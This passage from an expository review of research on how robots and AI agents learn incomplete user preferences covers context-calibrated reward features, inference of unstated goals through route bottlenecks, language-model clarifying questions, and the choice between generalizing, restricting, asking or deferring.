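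Neither answer works for this owner, because "irrelevant" makes the system produce a demonstration with a red mug and "relevant" stops it from producing the useful one with a green mug. Asking about each colour separately would take three more questions here and 80 in VIMA. Since the system redraws the mugs anyway, it could show the owner the pictures and let them cross out the ones they don't want. People generally find it easier to recognize what they want than to describe it. The robot would still need to learn what to do with a red mug, because crossing out a picture doesn't show the right behaviour.

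A feature can also matter only in some situations. An owner who watches a robot reach across a cold stove may correctly say that its distance from the stove is irrelevant, but it would be dangerous for the robot to act on that answer when the stove is hot.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, argue that the owner's underlying preference for safety stays the same in this example, and that the heat changes how much distance contributes to safety. They add a step between the features and the reward:

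φ′ᵢ(s) = fᵢ(φᵢ(s), s)

R(s) = w₁φ′₁(s) + w₂φ′₂(s) + … + wₖφ′ₖ(s)

Here φᵢ(s) is an ordinary feature, such as the distance from the stove in situation s. The function fᵢ is a small neural network that turns it into a *calibrated feature*, φ′ᵢ(s), which measures how well the robot respects that feature in that situation. The weights w represent the trade-offs between features, as before. The reward can then represent "keep away from the laptop, but only when the cup is full" without anyone writing the combination by hand.

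In their simulations, the researchers gave the simulated users this calibrated feature for the stove (all quantities run from 0 to 1):

| Stove heat | Distance 0.2 | Distance 0.5 | Distance 0.8 | Distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off (0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Barely on (0.1) | 0.06 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium (0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 1 |
| High (1) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 1 |

"Irrelevant" here means that every distance gets the same value, as in the top row. The other rows show why the label can't apply to the stove in general.

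To teach a calibrated feature, a person compares two situations and says in which one the robot better respects that feature, given the context, or says that the two are equal. The network learns from these answers using the Bradley-Terry formula, with φ′ in place of the reward. Equal answers count ten times as much in training because they show where the feature should have no effect. The robot then learns the weights from ordinary preference queries, and it can reuse the calibrated features when the person's priorities change.

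The simulated robot arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil past a stove. With calibrated features, it needed about a tenth as many preference queries as methods that learn a shared representation from many tasks. In the block task, when only the stove distance depended on context, it ranked 80% of pairs correctly after five queries, compared with 65% for the best alternative. When all three features depended on context, it ranked 81% correctly, compared with 74% for the best alternative.

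These counts exclude the earlier training, which took 100 comparisons for each calibrated feature. The alternatives received the same number at that stage, so the test was fair in this respect. However, when only one feature depended on context, the researchers specified which one it was for their own method, assuming a user would know.

The twelve people in *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features*, another version of the same paper, taught their own preferences with these comparisons. They made 100 about how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and 100 about how heat should affect the distance from the stove. Their ratings of the resulting models were:

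| Answers used in training | Average rating (4 to 28) | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3 | 3.3 |
| 25 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 22.7 | 1.8 |

The ratings levelled off after 50 answers, which should take four or five minutes. That is reasonable for one feature, but a kitchen with ten such features would take most of an hour.

Before answering, the participants described what they wanted. Seven of the twelve gave roughly the same general rule for the stove, that the robot should stay farther away the hotter the stove is. The other five each wanted something different. One wanted a fixed distance of half the countertop's width whenever the stove was on, and another wanted the robot to keep its distance from a hot stove "except when there's a spatula in hand". For the utensils, six people shared a general rule, two shared a more specific one, and four had rules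 of their own. A robot that assumed the most common preference would have been wrong, at least in detail, for about half of these people.

The researchers told participants to think about heat and sharpness, so the study doesn't show whether people would think of the context unprompted, as the owner by the cold stove would have to. In the simulations, the learned features often wrongly stayed relevant when the stove was off or the cup was empty, probably because randomly chosen situations almost never have a heat of exactly zero. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues did not see these failures in the user study, which used a fixed set of heat levels.

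### Goals that seem too obvious to state

People also leave out things they believe will happen anyway. In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025), a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. She doesn't know that the city has a metro, so she expects to cross the river and walk through the centre, and may be looking forward to both. She has no reason to mention them, because every route she can imagine includes them. The agent knows about the metro and sends her that way, so she misses both.

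A *bottleneck* is a place that every route must pass through. Here the river and the centre are bottlenecks in the tourist's picture of the city but not in the agent's. Tulli and colleagues assume that people's unstated goals are among the bottlenecks in their own picture. Because the user's exact beliefs are unknown, the agent starts from a set of possible beliefs. For each one, it tests every place by adding a large penalty for passing through it and planning again. If the best plan still goes through that place, the place is a bottleneck. Every bottleneck the agent finds becomes a candidate for an unstated goal.

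The agent then works out which candidates it can include in a single plan. It doesn't need to ask anything if it can include them all, because that plan satisfies the user whichever ones she cares about. It also stops if she confirms goals that no plan can achieve together. Otherwise, it asks whether she wants to pass through a particular place, and chooses the place s with the lowest expected number of questions:

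questions(s) = 1 + P(yes) · (further questions after yes) + P(no) · (further questions after no)

Suppose the candidates are the bridge, the centre and a market, and the market is closed. The agent should ask about the market first, because then it needs only one question. If the tourist doesn't care about the market, the agent can plan a route over the bridge and through the centre without asking about either. If she does care, no plan will work, and the agent can tell her so. Tulli and colleagues prove that it is always best to begin with the candidates that the agent can't reach at all.

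If the agent can reach either of two places but not both on one route, it asks about one of them. It needs to ask a second question only if the answer is "yes", so it asks 1.5 questions on average if "yes" and "no" are equally likely.

They tested the method in four kinds of simulated grid world against an agent that asked about every candidate:

| Grid | Questions with the method | Questions about everything |
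|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 2.0 to 3.3 | 3.7 to 4.8 |
| 6 × 6 | 3.2 to 4.3 | 3.7 to 7.7 |
| 8 × 8, except the Four Rooms world | 3.2 | 11.6 |

In the large version of Four Rooms, which has few bottlenecks, asking about everything also took only 3.2 questions. The savings elsewhere are substantial, but they are based on three runs per setting. On the 8 × 8 grids, sorting the candidates took more than five minutes, so the exact method would be too slow for a city or even a large house. The researchers did no user study.

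The method also makes the agent take any detour rather than ask a question. If the agent can reach both the bridge and the centre, it will take the tourist through both without mentioning the metro, even if she is tired and would prefer it. Some users would surely rather answer one more question than take a long walk.

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested whether language models can find unstated goals. In their example, a customer asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. Instead, the chatbot empties the customer's checking account at once and causes overdraft fees.

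They gave small open-weight models planning problems in which the machine knew only some of the user's goals. The models also saw the plan that the user expected, which contained clues to the rest. When asked to name all the goals, none of the models asked a question first. The researchers then had them write questions, which another language model answered with full knowledge of the goals. The table shows how often two of the models identified exactly the missing goals:

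| Type of problem | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, with answers | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 18% | 55% | 27% | 35% |
| Serving snacks | 24% | 32% | 25% | 22% |
| Driving deliveries | 32% | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| Planetary rovers | 29% | 39% | 56% | 52% |
| Satellites | 8% | 9% | 15% | 16% |

Asking helped Gemma a lot with the blocks but hardly helped Qwen overall. One reason is that, after hearing the user's replies, both models more often added goals the user didn't have. The share of the models' answers with such additions rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen. The model that played the user also gave some misleading replies. Larger models might do better, but the experiment shows that an agent can ask a sensible question and still draw the wrong conclusion from the reply.

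### Generalize, restrict, ask or defer

A designer has to decide what the robot does with an answer that covers only part of what it needs to know. The robot can generalize the answer to every value of the feature, as the 2023 method does. This makes sense when a mistake does little harm and is easy to see, because the owner can then correct it. In *Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions*, the owner steps in when the robot does something wrong, and the robot learns a feature that explains the failure and adjusts its policy. An experiment with 48 people found that this improved the robot's performance at household tasks and people's ratings of workload and usability. Learning from corrections works only if someone is watching and the first mistake does no lasting damage.

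The robot can instead restrict itself to the values that the owner has seen and accepted. It often loses very little by doing so. If the owner accepts blue and green mugs and the cupboard contains no others, the robot doesn't need to know whether the owner would accept a red one. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) draws on older work about incomplete preferences. That work distinguishes options that are best however the missing preferences are filled in from options that are best only for some ways of filling them in. A robot with an option of the first kind can act on it straight away.

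*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, applies a similar restriction to the side effects of a robot's actions. The agent changes only the parts of its surroundings that the user has explicitly permitted it to change, and it chooses its questions to limit the worst possible loss. The varied preferences in the stove study are another reason for restriction, since an agent's owner may not accept a value that most people do.

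Asking is worthwhile when the answer could change what the robot does and a mistake would be worse than the interruption. In Pathak and Krishna's experiments, four models initially did no better than always guessing the most common cause of a failure. After one answer from a simulated person, they were correct 70% to 81% of the time, about as often as the simulated person was. Their robot could also identify some causes without asking. When an object slipped from the gripper, classifiers identified the cause 99% of the time from force sensors but at most 55% of the time from camera images. So a robot should check its own sensors before it asks the owner why the mug fell, though it can't use them to find out whether the owner wants the mug.

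Deferring, or leaving the task to a person, is the best choice when a mistake can't be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) presents an agent that hands control to a mentor in unfamiliar situations. Under standard assumptions, the agent does nearly as well as the mentor and gradually needs less help. But to recognize an unfamiliar situation, it needs a measure of how similar two situations are. Whether a glass mug is similar enough to a ceramic one depends partly on what the owner wants, so the designer can't choose that measure without the owner.

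A robot can also ask questions to find out whether it has to defer. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, the agent asks about as few side effects as possible until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. If none exists, it can tell the owner specifically why it left the job undone, for example because every route to the table passes too close to the hot stove.
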